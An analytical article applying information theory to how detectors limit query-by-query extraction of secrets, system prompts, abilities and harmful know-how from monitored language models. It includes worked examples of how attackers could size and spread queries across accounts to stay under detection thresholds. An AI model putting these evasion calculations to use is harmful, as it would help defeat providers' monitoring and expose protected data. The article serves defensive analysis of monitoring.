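# How detection limits what a patient attacker can extract from a monitored language model

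## What does a detector change for someone extracting information query by query?

In query-by-query extraction, an attacker sends a language model many messages to obtain something its provider wants to protect, such as a secret, a skill or forbidden instructions. Each query, meaning one message and the model's answer to it, reveals a little. Providers offer their models to anyone with an account, and they can infer little about a user's intent from the account alone. Most users want ordinary help. An attacker can ask outright, but the model may refuse, and the request is easy to notice. Asking in small pieces takes longer but draws less attention. Providers respond with detectors, which are systems that flag queries, accounts or groups of accounts as likely extraction.

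The attacker can reach the system only through queries. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025), whose experiments used a simulated office assistant, describes an attacker who knows roughly how the system works, for instance that it looks up company documents before it answers. This attacker can choose each query based on all earlier answers, but cannot read the assistant's hidden instructions or browse the documents directly. The provider can read every query, and it can refuse one, suspend an account or call in a human reviewer, but it does not know which user is the attacker.

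A provider has reason to want a detector even if it has trained its model well to keep secrets. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies an old rule of software engineering, that no system of any size is free of defects, and concludes that operators should expect some attacks to get through and should monitor the system once it is in use. This is a position paper that argues by analogy with ordinary computer security, and it does not show that monitoring works.

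### What the attacker is after

Zhang and colleagues list fourteen kinds of threat to applications built on language models. Three of them correspond to the targets relevant here: leakage of sensitive data, theft of the model by distillation, and misuse.

One target is confidential text, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users do not see) or a document that the assistant retrieves while preparing an answer. Extracting even part of the text can be a serious breach. Balashov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns which company a firm plans to buy but never sees the terms.

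An attacker may also want to copy a model's abilities. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a frontier model as "expensive to train and cheap to query", and this difference makes distillation attractive. In distillation, the attacker collects the model's answers and trains another model on them until it acquires the same abilities. No single answer is secret, since customers pay for the same kind of answers. The provider's loss comes from the total collected, which can be large (Anthropic reported distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in 2026).

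The last target is harmful know-how that the model would refuse to provide all at once. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that in reported misuse the harm rarely comes from a single request. Each request can be harmless on its own, and many honest users make similar ones.

### How much an answer gives away

Balashov and colleagues use a simple example in which a confidential file contains a nine-digit project code. To the attacker, every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely in each place, so there are a billion possible codes.

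Entropy is the attacker's uncertainty about the target, in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) uses a logarithm because the entropies of independent parts then add. A random decimal digit has about 3.32 bits of entropy, so a random nine-digit code has about 29.9. Thirty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining candidates would therefore identify the code. When the possibilities are not equally likely, entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each possibility, and it is lower. Entropy also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows the three digits that begin every code in the department faces only about 20 bits.

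Mutual information is the average number of bits that an answer reveals about the target. It equals the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

where S is the secret and O the answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, read this quantity as the leakage of a query, and the same reading applies throughout what follows. For the nine-digit code, and an attacker who starts with no knowledge of it, the arithmetic gives:

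| What the answer conveys | Leakage (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| The whole code | 29.9 |
| One digit | 3.3 |
| Whether the first digit is 5 or higher | 1 |
| A hint on that same point, right three times in four | 0.19 |
| Whether the code is one particular number | 0.00000003 |

The query in the bottom row has low mutual information even though a "yes" would give the attacker everything, because mutual information is an average over all possible answers and a "yes" comes once in a billion tries. The row above it shows a typical low-leakage query, whose answer reveals a fraction of a bit and may even mislead the attacker.

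Balashov and colleagues note that even a refusal can tell the attacker something, because a model may word it differently depending on whether it has the information. Some services also show the probabilities of the words in an answer or the model's reasoning, and Kaneko and Baldwin count all of this as part of what a query returns.

Bits suit the code perfectly and other targets less well. A page of confidential prose has an entropy in principle, but nobody can list all the pages it might have been. So Kaneko and Baldwin count a system prompt as extracted once the recovered text reaches a similarity of 0.80 with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. For harmful output, their target is a yes-or-no flag for whether the model produced something harmful. This flag carries at most one bit, whether the answer contains a sentence of know-how or a whole manual, so it shows that the attacker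 succeeded but not how much they extracted. Abilities are even harder to reduce to a list of possible values. Khilar measures them by training a small model on the answers and counting the points it gains on a set of school mathematics problems. The bit is still the right unit for the theory, but for abilities and know-how it is more a guide to reasoning than something anyone has measured.

### How much a query gives the attacker away

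The provider already knows the code. What it wants to learn is whether a stream of queries comes from an attacker or belongs to ordinary traffic, the queries that honest users send. Relative entropy measures how fast evidence on that question builds up. For each kind of query x, take the probability P(x) that the attacker sends it and the probability Q(x) that an ordinary user does, and average the logarithm of their ratio over what the attacker sends:

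D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose that 1% of ordinary queries to the office assistant concern project codes, compared with 10% of the attacker's. A query about codes is then ten times as likely from the attacker as from an ordinary user, while a query about anything else is slight evidence of an ordinary user. The attacker's queries provide an average of 0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99), or about 0.14 nats of evidence each.

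Khilar uses a standard result from sequential testing to turn such a number, D, into a waiting time. The best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α)/D observations, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With α at 1%, that is about 32 of the attacker's queries. If half of the queries concerned codes instead of a tenth, it would be three. The result assumes that observations are independent and that the provider already knows which account to examine, so detection takes longer in practice.

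If the attacker's queries have exactly the same distribution as ordinary traffic, relative entropy is zero and monitoring cannot detect the attacker, however long it continues. Relative entropy is infinite if the attacker sends something that no honest user ever sends, and a single such query is enough for detection.

### Detection rates, false alarms and memory

A real detector does not report nats. It computes a score and flags whatever exceeds a threshold, and two rates describe how well this goes. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Balashov and colleagues trained a detector on conversations that they had synthesized themselves, and it caught 90% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10% but only 75% at a rate of 5%. (Their introduction gives 96% at 5% for what appears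 to be the same method, so the trade-off is a safer thing to take from the paper than either level.)

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. If a hundred out of a million conversations are extraction, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 honest conversations. A provider that suspended everyone flagged would be wrong more than 99% of the time. So the provider sets the threshold higher, and the attacker can still do anything that scores below it.

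A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case. Brown and colleagues count the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something. Khilar counts the weeks in which the alarm goes off without a campaign, which is a coordinated series of extraction queries from one or more accounts. A small rate per query can add up over many queries. If one query in a thousand triggers a false alarm and the errors are independent, an honest user who sends fifty queries has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on trapping people who copy models, makes the same point about heavy users and also checks false alarms over whole sessions.

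The detector in *Let Them Steal* also has memory. It adds up evidence from past queries into a suspicion score during a session and triggers the trap when the score passes 0.6. No pattern of heavy but legitimate use triggered it, though the margin was thin. For the most demanding pattern, rapid questions about definitions like those a student might send before an exam, the 95th percentile of the score was 0.57.

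A memoryless detector judges each query alone, so it cannot combine the evidence from ten mildly odd queries. Many real systems have limited memory. The standard monitor that Brown and colleagues describe covers only the current conversation, so its memory ends when the attacker opens a new one. Their own monitor compares conversations across accounts. The scope of a detector's memory therefore matters as much as whether it has any, because an attacker with many accounts can spread queries across them so that a detector with a narrow scope never considers them together.

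### Fewer revealing queries, and more of them

Without a detector, the attacker would send the most revealing query that the model will answer. With one, an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to drop every query that would probably raise a flag. Balashov and colleagues suggest that the dropped queries "might be exactly the high-capacity ones", meaning those whose answers would have leaked the most. The attacker then needs more queries, because the remaining ones reveal less.

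Suppose the provider flags any attempt to obtain the nine-digit code, one of its digits, or a straight answer about a digit, leaving the attacker with hints worth 0.19 bits each. At one bit per query, extracting the code's thirty bits takes thirty queries. At 0.19 bits, it takes at least 158, and each query is another chance to be flagged. The code can still leak in this example, but extracting it takes about five times as many queries.

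All of this assumes that revealing queries are also conspicuous. That is plausible for the project code, since few honest employees ask for other people's codes. But the definitions don't guarantee it. Leakage relates the answer to the target, while visibility relates the query to ordinary traffic, so a query can score high on one and low on the other. None of the detectors discussed here computes bits of leakage. They use wording, topics and patterns of use, which can mislead in both directions. Khilar found that honest users benchmarking a model from several accounts set off the alarm about as often as distillation did. The assumption looks weakest for abilities, because a good answer to an everyday question can also be a good training example.

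Even where the assumption holds, small queries are not necessarily safer. The attacker needs more of them, so the overall risk depends on whether the chance of detecting each one falls faster than their number rises. A detector that remembers earlier queries can also combine evidence across them, and evidence too weak to flag one query may be enough to flag a hundred. Against such a detector, an attacker who must stay under a fixed risk of detection may get much less than double the information by doubling the number of queries.

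Leakage can stop growing before total extraction, the point at which almost no uncertainty about the target remains. If a query can leak up to C bits, then N queries can leak up to N × C, but the actual leakage need not rise with that ceiling. For example, a model that gives the same 0.19-bit hint every time leaks 0.19 bits with its first answer and nothing with later ones. The ceiling therefore doesn't support the conclusion Balashov and colleagues draw from it, that an attacker with unlimited queries will eventually get the secret.

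## How many queries does full extraction take when nobody is watching?

Without a detector, the number of queries needed for full extraction depends on how uncertain the attacker is at the start and how much of that uncertainty each answer removes. Any extra queries needed to evade a detector add to this baseline.

### A floor on the number of queries

The chain rule for mutual information splits the total leakage of N answers into one term per answer:

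I(S; O₁, …, O_N) = I(S; O₁) + I(S; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(S; O_N | O₁, …, O_{N−1})

Each term is what one answer adds for an attacker who already has the earlier ones. If no term exceeds ℓ bits, then N answers leak at most N × ℓ bits. Total extraction takes the target's whole entropy, H(S), so it needs

N ≥ H(S) / ℓ

queries. Balashov and colleagues derive the same bound. It covers attackers who choose each query in light of earlier answers, because every term already takes those answers into account.

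The nine-digit code holds 29.9 bits, so extracting it takes at least 30 truthful yes-or-no answers. Balashov and colleagues came close to this minimum in a simulated case study, recovering an n-bit secret with about n yes-or-no queries and a success rate above 99%. If each answer reveals only 0.1 bits, the minimum for the code rises to about 300 queries.

Unreliable answers raise it much further. A yes-or-no answer that is right with probability p leaks at most

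1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If the answer is right 60% of the time, that is 0.029 bits, and the floor is about 1,030 queries. At 55% it is 0.0072 bits, and the floor is about 4,100. Halving the answer's edge over a coin toss makes extraction about four times as long, because the leakage shrinks with the square of the edge.

Noisy answers also make the floor harder to reach. An attacker could ask each of thirty yes-or-no questions about 200 times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this recovers the whole code in about 94% of attempts, but it takes 6,000 queries. An attacker who chooses each query based on all the earlier answers can get much closer to the floor of 1,030.

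In this bound, ℓ must be the largest leakage per query at any stage of the attack, which can be far more than any query leaks at the start. Suppose the office assistant will only confirm or deny that the code is on a given list of a thousand numbers. The first answer leaks about 0.00002 bits, and dividing 29.9 by that would give a floor of 1.4 million queries. But the attacker can cover all possible codes with a million lists. After finding the list that contains the code, the attacker needs only ten more queries to identify it, using lists padded with numbers already excluded, and each of those queries leaks about one bit. The whole attack therefore takes at most about a million queries.

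### When more queries add nothing

Actual leakage can stay far below the ceiling of N × ℓ when answers repeat. Suppose the assistant always gives the same answer to the same query, and the attacker uses the same thirty yes-or-no queries as before, each with a 60% chance of a right answer. In 1,030 queries the attacker could go through the set about 34 times. The ceiling is 29.9 bits, but the answers leak at most 30 × 0.029, or 0.87 bits, because repeated answers add no information.

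Wrong answers can still leak a secret. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong every time, an attacker who knows this can reverse it and learn a full bit. An error stops the attacker when it persists and they cannot recognise it. For example, if the assistant retrieves an old file with an unrelated code in it, its answers will agree with each other perfectly and leak nothing about the current code.

Kaneko and Baldwin treat the ceiling as the actual amount when they extend their theory to targets with many possible values. They assume that the answers are independent of each other once the target is fixed, and they write the total leakage as exactly N times the leakage of one answer. That assumption only implies that the total is at most N times the leakage of one answer. If a hundred answers about a yes-or-no target were each right 60% of the time, their equation would give a total leakage of 2.9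 bits, but the target contains only one bit.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far leakage from recent models falls below a simple projection. The researchers told eight proprietary models to protect a random number, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then estimated how many bits of uncertainty remained for an attacker who read the models' answers to harmless requests. A two-digit number starts at 6.64 bits. After the attack, 0.54 bits remained with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.06 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6.52 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 6.62 with GPT-5.4 nano, so the last two models leaked almost nothing. For numbers of four digits or more, the attacker never beat chance against those two, even at the query count that worked best.

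The two models may still leak information. Fairoze and colleagues collected ten responses for each pairing of a secret with a prompt. At 0.029 bits per response, ten responses would leak at most 0.3 of the 13.3 bits in a four-digit number, which would be hard to tell from chance. The result does show that a large number of queries doesn't guarantee progress, and that models released within months of each other can differ enormously.

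### Accepting some risk of failure

So far the attacker has wanted certainty. An attacker who is content to be right nine times in ten needs less information, and Fano's inequality gives a limit on how much less. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the standard form for a target with M equally likely values. In bits, it is

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

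where I is the information that the attacker's final guess carries about the target. To make errors rare, the attacker needs I to come close to log₂ M, the uncertainty at the start.

A slightly sharper version is more useful for small targets. Write ε for the failure rate that the attacker accepts and h(ε) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. Combined with the chain rule, Fano's inequality then gives

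N ≥ [ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1) ] / ℓ

An attacker who accepts a 10% chance of failure needs 26.4 bits instead of 29.9 to extract the nine-digit code. If answers are right 60% of the time, this lowers the minimum from 1,030 queries to about 910.

This is also only a lower bound. With truthful yes-or-no answers and a 10% failure rate, the bound is 27 queries, but the attacker needs all 30. Halving the candidates 27 times still leaves seven or eight, and a guess among those is right only about 13% of the time.

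A near miss is often good enough. For example, an experimenter may count a system prompt as extracted at a similarity of 0.80. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to guesses that only have to land within a set distance of the target. If the attacker accepts one wrong digit in the code, each guess covers 82 codes, itself and the 81 that differ from it in a single digit. This saves log₂ 82, or 6.4 bits, and lowers the floor at 60% accuracy to about 810 queries. The same calculation for a system prompt would require counting all the texts at least 0.80 similar to the original and all the prompts a developer might have written, and neither number is known.

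### A formula that fails for yes-or-no targets

Kaneko and Baldwin propose a simpler rule. Their main theorem says that for any kind of target, and any attacker, the number of queries is at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

where I_max is the leakage of the most revealing query. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both authors work, presents the rule as a way for providers to decide how much their models should disclose.

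The theorem is false as stated. If a target is equally likely to be yes or no and the model answers truthfully, one query leaks one bit and settles the answer. Yet the formula requires log₂(1,000), or about ten, queries at an accepted error of 0.001, and about twenty at one in a million. For this kind of target, Fano's inequality gives N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / ℓ. This bound never exceeds 1/ℓ, however small the error, and gives one query in the example.

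The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin begin correctly, with Fano's inequality. The uncertainty that an error rate of ε leaves room for must be at least H(T) − N × I_max, where T is the target. They then say that this uncertainty is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N × I_max is at least log₂(1/ε). But those two statements together only imply

N × I_max > H(T) − log₂(1/ε)

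The logarithm should be subtracted from the entropy, and they have put it in the entropy's place. For a yes-or-no target, the right-hand side is negative at any error below one half, so the argument establishes nothing. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contains the same step. (The proof also measures I_max before any answers have arrived, which is the error in the example with the lists.)

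For large targets the formula is usually true but much too weak. Kaneko and Baldwin themselves give a valid form of Fano's inequality for a target with K possible values, and then replace it with log₂(1/ε) on the grounds that K is large. That step is legitimate, but it throws away most of the bound. For the nine-digit code, with answers that are right 60% of the time, the two compare as follows:

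| Accepted failure rate | Bits needed (Fano) | Minimum queries (Fano) | log₂(1/ε) | Minimum queries (formula) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 13.9 | 481 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 10% | 26.4 | 911 | 3.3 | 115 |
| 1% | 29.5 | 1,017 | 6.6 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 29.9 | 1,028 | 10.0 | 344 |

A provider that used the last column to set a query limit would think the code is much easier to extract than it is. The formula fails here too at extremely small error rates. For an error rate of one in a trillion, it requires 40 truthful answers, although 30 are enough to identify the code with certainty.

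When answers about a yes-or-no target are noisy, the attacker has to keep collecting them, and the number needed grows with log(1/ε). Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem describes an attacker who adds up evidence for yes and for no and stops once one side is far enough ahead. This is a sequential probability ratio test, which a provider might also run on an account. The correct divisor for the logarithm is the relative entropy between the answers expected if the target is yes and those expected if it is no, because the evidence builds up at that rate.

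Kaneko and Baldwin equate mutual information with the average of this relative entropy and the one with the two distributions swapped, and say that the two quantities differ by a factor between 1 and 2. In the appendix they even use the symbol for mutual information to denote the average log-likelihood ratio, which is a relative entropy. Mutual information actually compares each of the two distributions of answers with the mixture of both, and for a yes-or-no target it can never exceed one bit. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.117 bits and the mutual information is 0.029 bits, a factor of four. For truthful answers, the relative entropy is infinite and the mutual information is one bit.

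The formula log₂(1/ε)/I overstates the minimum number of queries for yes-or-no targets, even when the answers are noisy. At 60% accuracy and an error of 0.001, it gives 344 queries, but a simple majority vote over about 240 independent answers is enough. An attacker who stops as soon as one side leads by 18 answers needs only about 90 on average. In this case the formula estimates how many queries are sufficient, but Kaneko and Baldwin present it as the number necessary.

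The MBZUAI paper's closing rule for providers, that an attacker's best progress over N queries is limited to N × I, still holds if I is the largest leakage at any stage. This limit follows from the chain rule and doesn't depend on the faulty step. The paper's claim that the attacker needs about 1/ε queries when almost nothing leaks does not hold for a fixed secret. If the leakage is zero, more queries don't help, and the attacker can only guess.

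### Measured query counts

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments can be informative even though the theorem is wrong. They used seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Each attack tried to recover a system prompt, obtain harmful output, or recover articles that the researchers had trained a model to forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with word probabilities, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. Each attack ended when it succeeded or reached 2,000 queries.

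Attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers could see only the answer, about a hundred when they could see word probabilities, and a few dozen when they could see the full reasoning. (MBZUAI reports "thousands" for answers alone, which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000.) Visible reasoning can therefore help an attacker more than a large increase in the number of queries allowed.

The researchers then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, which use earlier answers to choose the next query, the slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only reworded a fixed request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to +0.26.

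The adaptive slopes are good evidence, at least within these experiments, that the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage. They are not evidence that the numerator is log₂(1/ε), because any rule that divides a constant by leakage, including the entropy bound, produces a slope of −1. Only the height of the line could distinguish such rules. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack fell below their theoretical line, but they give no value of ε for the experiments, so a reader cannot check where that line should be. The leakage on the horizontal axis is an estimate, made by trained networks, of how much the model's output reveals about whether the attack succeeded. It does not measure leakage about the hidden text, so multiplying it by the number of queries does not give the number of bits extracted from a system prompt.

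The contrast with fixed attacks is weaker than it looks, because part of it comes from the experiment's design. A fixed attack ignores word probabilities, so when the provider shows them, the estimated leakage rises but the number of queries stays the same. This moves the attack's points sideways on the plot and pushes the slope towards zero. The query cap may flatten the slope further, since an attack that would have needed 10,000 queries stops at 2,000.

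Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. More predictable output leaked less and took more queries to exploit, and the slope stayed near −1. Providers can therefore slow extraction without hiding anything by making output more predictable, although MBZUAI notes that this makes answers more repetitive.

All seven models came out between July 2024 and April 2025, so the counts of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen describe systems at least a year and a half old by October 2026. Newer measurements by Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the advantage of adapting prompts also depends on the model. For four-digit secrets, choosing prompts based on the digits already recovered raised the share extracted in full from 44% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

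## When do smaller queries lower the risk of being caught?

An attacker who makes each query leak a tenth as much needs about ten times as many queries, so smaller queries lower the risk of being caught only if each one is less than about a tenth as likely to be flagged.

### A price on each flag

Balashov and colleagues treat the attacker's problem as a trade between information and exposure. The attacker chooses T queries to maximise

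I(S; O₁, …, O_T) − λ Σ Pr(D_t = 1)

where D_t is 1 if the detector raises a flag at query t. The first term is the total leakage in bits. The sum is the expected number of flags, and λ is the number of bits the attacker would give up to avoid one flag. Balashov and colleagues say only that λ is large. If λ is 30, a certain flag costs the attacker as much as the whole nine-digit code is worth.

Their simpler attacker, who drops every query likely to raise a flag, may lose the most revealing ones. Khilar found something similar for distillation, where the least detectable campaign lost 79% of the gain. Capping the risk of each query also doesn't limit the total risk. An attacker who rejects any query with a risk above 1% can still send 300 queries at 0.9% each, and if the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 93%.

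The penalty counts every query, but it overstates the risk for an attacker who only cares whether a flag ever occurs. Thirty queries at 5% each produce 1.5 expected flags, while the chance of at least one is 79%. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this bound to plan for control systems. The bound is close to the actual chance when the sum is small. For 300 queries at 0.05% each, the sum is 15% and the chance of at least one flag is 14%.

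### A limit on the total risk

Balashov and colleagues mention that the attacker's wish to avoid flags could enter as a constraint instead of a penalty, but they write out only the penalty. The choice matters because even a large penalty for failure cannot guarantee a limit on the risk of failure. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) make this point in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, where they plan routes for small passenger aircraft around storms and no-fly zones. The passengers accept at most a 0.001% chance of entering one. The planner divides this allowed risk among the steps of the route, unevenly if that gives a better route.

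Suppose an extraction query carries a 5% risk of being flagged per bit, so 5% for a one-bit query and 0.5% for a tenth of a bit. The penalty then subtracts 0.05 × λ bits for every bit gained, so an attacker with λ below 20 tries to extract the whole code, and one with λ above 20 sends nothing. No value of λ gives the attacker a reason to stop partway. But an attacker who accepts a total risk of 10% extracts about two bits and then stops. The penalty doesn't describe this second attacker, who is the relevant one for a provider worried about small, quiet leaks.

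Even when some λ would produce the desired risk, it can be hard to find. *Data-Injection Attacks* (2021), which concerns false measurements in power grids, uses a weight λ in the same way and calls choosing it to reach a given detection probability "a challenging task". The paper instead gives an upper bound on that probability, which shows how large a λ is sufficient. A similar problem arises in training controllers. According to *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), a small penalty leads to serious violations of the limit and a large one tends to make training oscillate. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints in deep learning, includes a small classification example in which a method that adjusts the weight during training was much easier to tune than a fixed weight.

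*Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) analyzes a sender who wants to transmit as much data as possible while a watcher tries to tell the transmission from background noise. Under a fixed limit on how distinguishable the two can be, the sender does best by using every available time slot at reduced power, even though this gives the watcher more to observe. This works because halving the power of a weak radio signal roughly halves the data per slot but cuts the evidence per slot to about a quarter. Someone questioning a language model gets the same advantage only if smaller queries reduce suspicion that quickly too.

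### Four detectors without memory

Take a memoryless detector that flags a query leaking i bits with probability p(i). The attacker wants a 30-bit secret, sends queries of equal size and has to stop at the first flag. If the flags are independent, the attacker finishes with probability

(1 − p(i))^(30/i)

Balashov and colleagues give no values for p(i). The four versions below are illustrations, and the results are arithmetic, not measurements.

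(a) The detector never flags a query that leaks 0.1 bits or less. An attacker who sends 300 queries of 0.1 bits is certain to get the secret, however well the detector catches larger queries. The attacker needs ten times as many queries as at one bit per query, but this matters only if something else, such as a query limit, stops the attack first.

(b) The chance that a query is caught is proportional to the number of bits it leaks, with p = 0.05i. An attacker succeeds 21% of the time with 30 one-bit queries and 22% of the time with 300 queries of 0.1 bits. Each small query is a tenth as risky, but the attacker needs ten times as many, so using smaller queries gains almost nothing.

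(c) The chance p that a query is flagged is proportional to the square of the number of bits i it leaks, with p = 0.05i². An attacker using one-bit queries still succeeds 21% of the time. With 0.1-bit queries, the chance of a flag is only 0.05% per query, and the attacker succeeds 86% of the time.

(d) The detector behaves as in (c), but every query also has a 0.001 chance of a false flag, however much it leaks. Smaller queries now help the attacker only down to about 0.14 bits, where the chance of success peaks at 65%.

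| Leakage per query (bits) | Queries needed | Success in (b) | Success in (c) | Success in (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 22% | 47% | 44% |
| 0.14 | 214 | 22% | 81% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 22% | 86% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 22% | 99% | 5% |

Over the whole attack in (d), the expected number of flags is 0.03/i from false alarms and 1.5i from real suspicion. Smaller queries raise the first number and lower the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best query size is i = √(0.001/0.05), or 0.14 bits. This doesn't depend on the size of the secret, so the best query size for a 60-bit secret would still be 0.14 bits, although the chance of success would fall to about 43%.

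False alarms therefore help protect the secret, but they also flag honest users. An honest user who sends 214 queries to the detector in (d) has a 19% chance of a false flag. If the provider reduces the false-alarm rate to one in ten thousand, that user's risk falls to about 2%, but the attacker can then switch to queries of about 0.045 bits and succeed 87% of the time.

A failed attempt can still give the attacker useful information. In (b), the attacker collects about 15 bits on average before the first flag or the end of the attack, whether each query extracts one bit or a tenth of a bit. Half the code's entropy may be of little use, but half of a confidential document could be useful.

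### How fast suspicion has to fall

As long as each query's risk is low, smaller queries are safer if p(i)/i, the risk of a flag per bit extracted, falls as the queries shrink, and riskier if it rises. The penalised objective depends on the same ratio, because the penalty for extracting 30 bits is λ × 30 × p(i)/i. The two approaches therefore lead to the same query size, even where they lead to different amounts extracted.

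The ratio can easily rise. For example, a detector might flag 5% of all queries about project codes, regardless of how much information each one requests. Thirty one-bit queries would then all go unflagged 21% of the time, and 300 queries of 0.1 bits about once in five million attempts. A single request for the whole code would go unflagged 95% of the time. If the model were willing to answer it, splitting the request would be a mistake.

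The same question arises in research on hidden messages. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied someone who hides a fixed amount of data in a collection of images, while an investigator runs a detector on each image and combines the results. Ker found that the best way to divide the data depends on how the investigator combines them. If the investigator only counts the images with a positive reading, the hider should fill a few images completely, because a full image adds no more to the count than any other positive one. If the investigator averages the readings, the size of the pieces makes no difference. If the investigator uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the readings fit the presence and absence of hidden data, the hider should spread a small amount thinly but concentrate a large amount, according to Ker's analysis.

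These investigators pool their evidence, so they are not memoryless. But the hider facing the counting test, much like the attacker in (b) to (d), is minimising the detector's response per unit of data. An intermediate size was never best in Ker's calculations for the likelihood-ratio test. However, in *Observing Bag Gain in JPEG Batch Steganography*, Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich found that, in their setting, spreading data over several images helps most at an intermediate number of images, which depends on the hiding method and the source of the images, among other things.

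Ker assumes that hiding more data shifts the whole distribution of a detector's scores upwards without changing its shape, and found this roughly true of one of the two image detectors he examined. Suppose the same holds for detectors of extraction queries, with bell-shaped scores that shift in proportion to leakage. If the threshold is set to flag 5% of one-bit queries and 0.1% of queries that leak nothing, the attacker's best query size is about 0.2 bits, with a 68% chance of success, close to the result in (d). As queries get smaller, their scores fall further below the threshold, and suspicion drops steeply before levelling off at the false-alarm rate.

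Whether smaller queries lower the risk depends heavily on what the detector's score responds to. If the score is proportional to an answer's edge over a coin toss rather than to the bits it leaks, it falls more slowly than leakage as queries shrink, because leakage falls with the square of that edge. With the same threshold as before, the attacker's best chance drops to about 34%, at a query size of roughly 0.3 bits. Knowing only that small queries look less suspicious therefore doesn't help a provider much, since both detectors give them lower scores than large ones, but the attacker's best chance is twice as high against the detector that scores bits.

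### If the assumptions fail

The formula uses the minimum number of queries, 30/i, but attackers who rely on noisy answers may need far more. If answers are right 60% of the time, an attacker who somehow kept to the minimum of about 1,030 queries would get past the detector in (d) 34% of the time. An attacker who made 6,000 queries and took majority answers would get past it about 0.2% of the time.

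The assumption that flags are independent is also doubtful. A detector with fixed rules tends to give similar queries the same result, so if it misses one, it will probably miss the next. In the extreme case where it flags either all of the attacker's queries or none, thirty queries at 5% each all go undetected 95% of the time, compared with 21% if flags were independent. Dependence can also raise the total risk, but by Boole's inequality never above the sum of the risks of the individual queries. In (c), an attacker using 300 queries of 0.1 bits therefore faces a total risk of at most 15%.

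A flag may also lead only to a replaced answer, without ending the attack. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), a defence for system prompts, examines each answer on its own. It measures the average probability of the answer's words for a model that has the system prompt, then checks whether that value is more typical of answers given with the prompt or without it. If the answer appears to leak the prompt, the system replaces it with one generated from a dummy prompt of similar length that contains nothing secret. Jiang and colleagues prefer this to a refusal, because a refusal that appears only when the original answer would have leaked can confirm an attacker's guess.

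The user's session continues after a flagged answer is replaced, so the attacker can try again. If a flag only withheld that answer, extracting 30 bits with one-bit queries and a 5% flag rate would take about 32 queries on average instead of 30. Silent replacement requires slightly more because the attacker can't tell which answers to ignore. If the replacements are random, the minimum is about 36 queries. This is still a much smaller obstacle than suspending the account, which would stop the attacker nearly four times out of five at the same flag rate.

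The last assumption is that the attacker knows p(i). An attacker who faces the detector in (d) but believes it is the one in (c) might choose queries of 0.01 bits, and would succeed 5% of the time instead of the expected 99%. Testing the detector first is difficult, because at a flag rate of 0.001 the attacker needs about 10,000 queries to see ten flags, and may lose an account with each flag.

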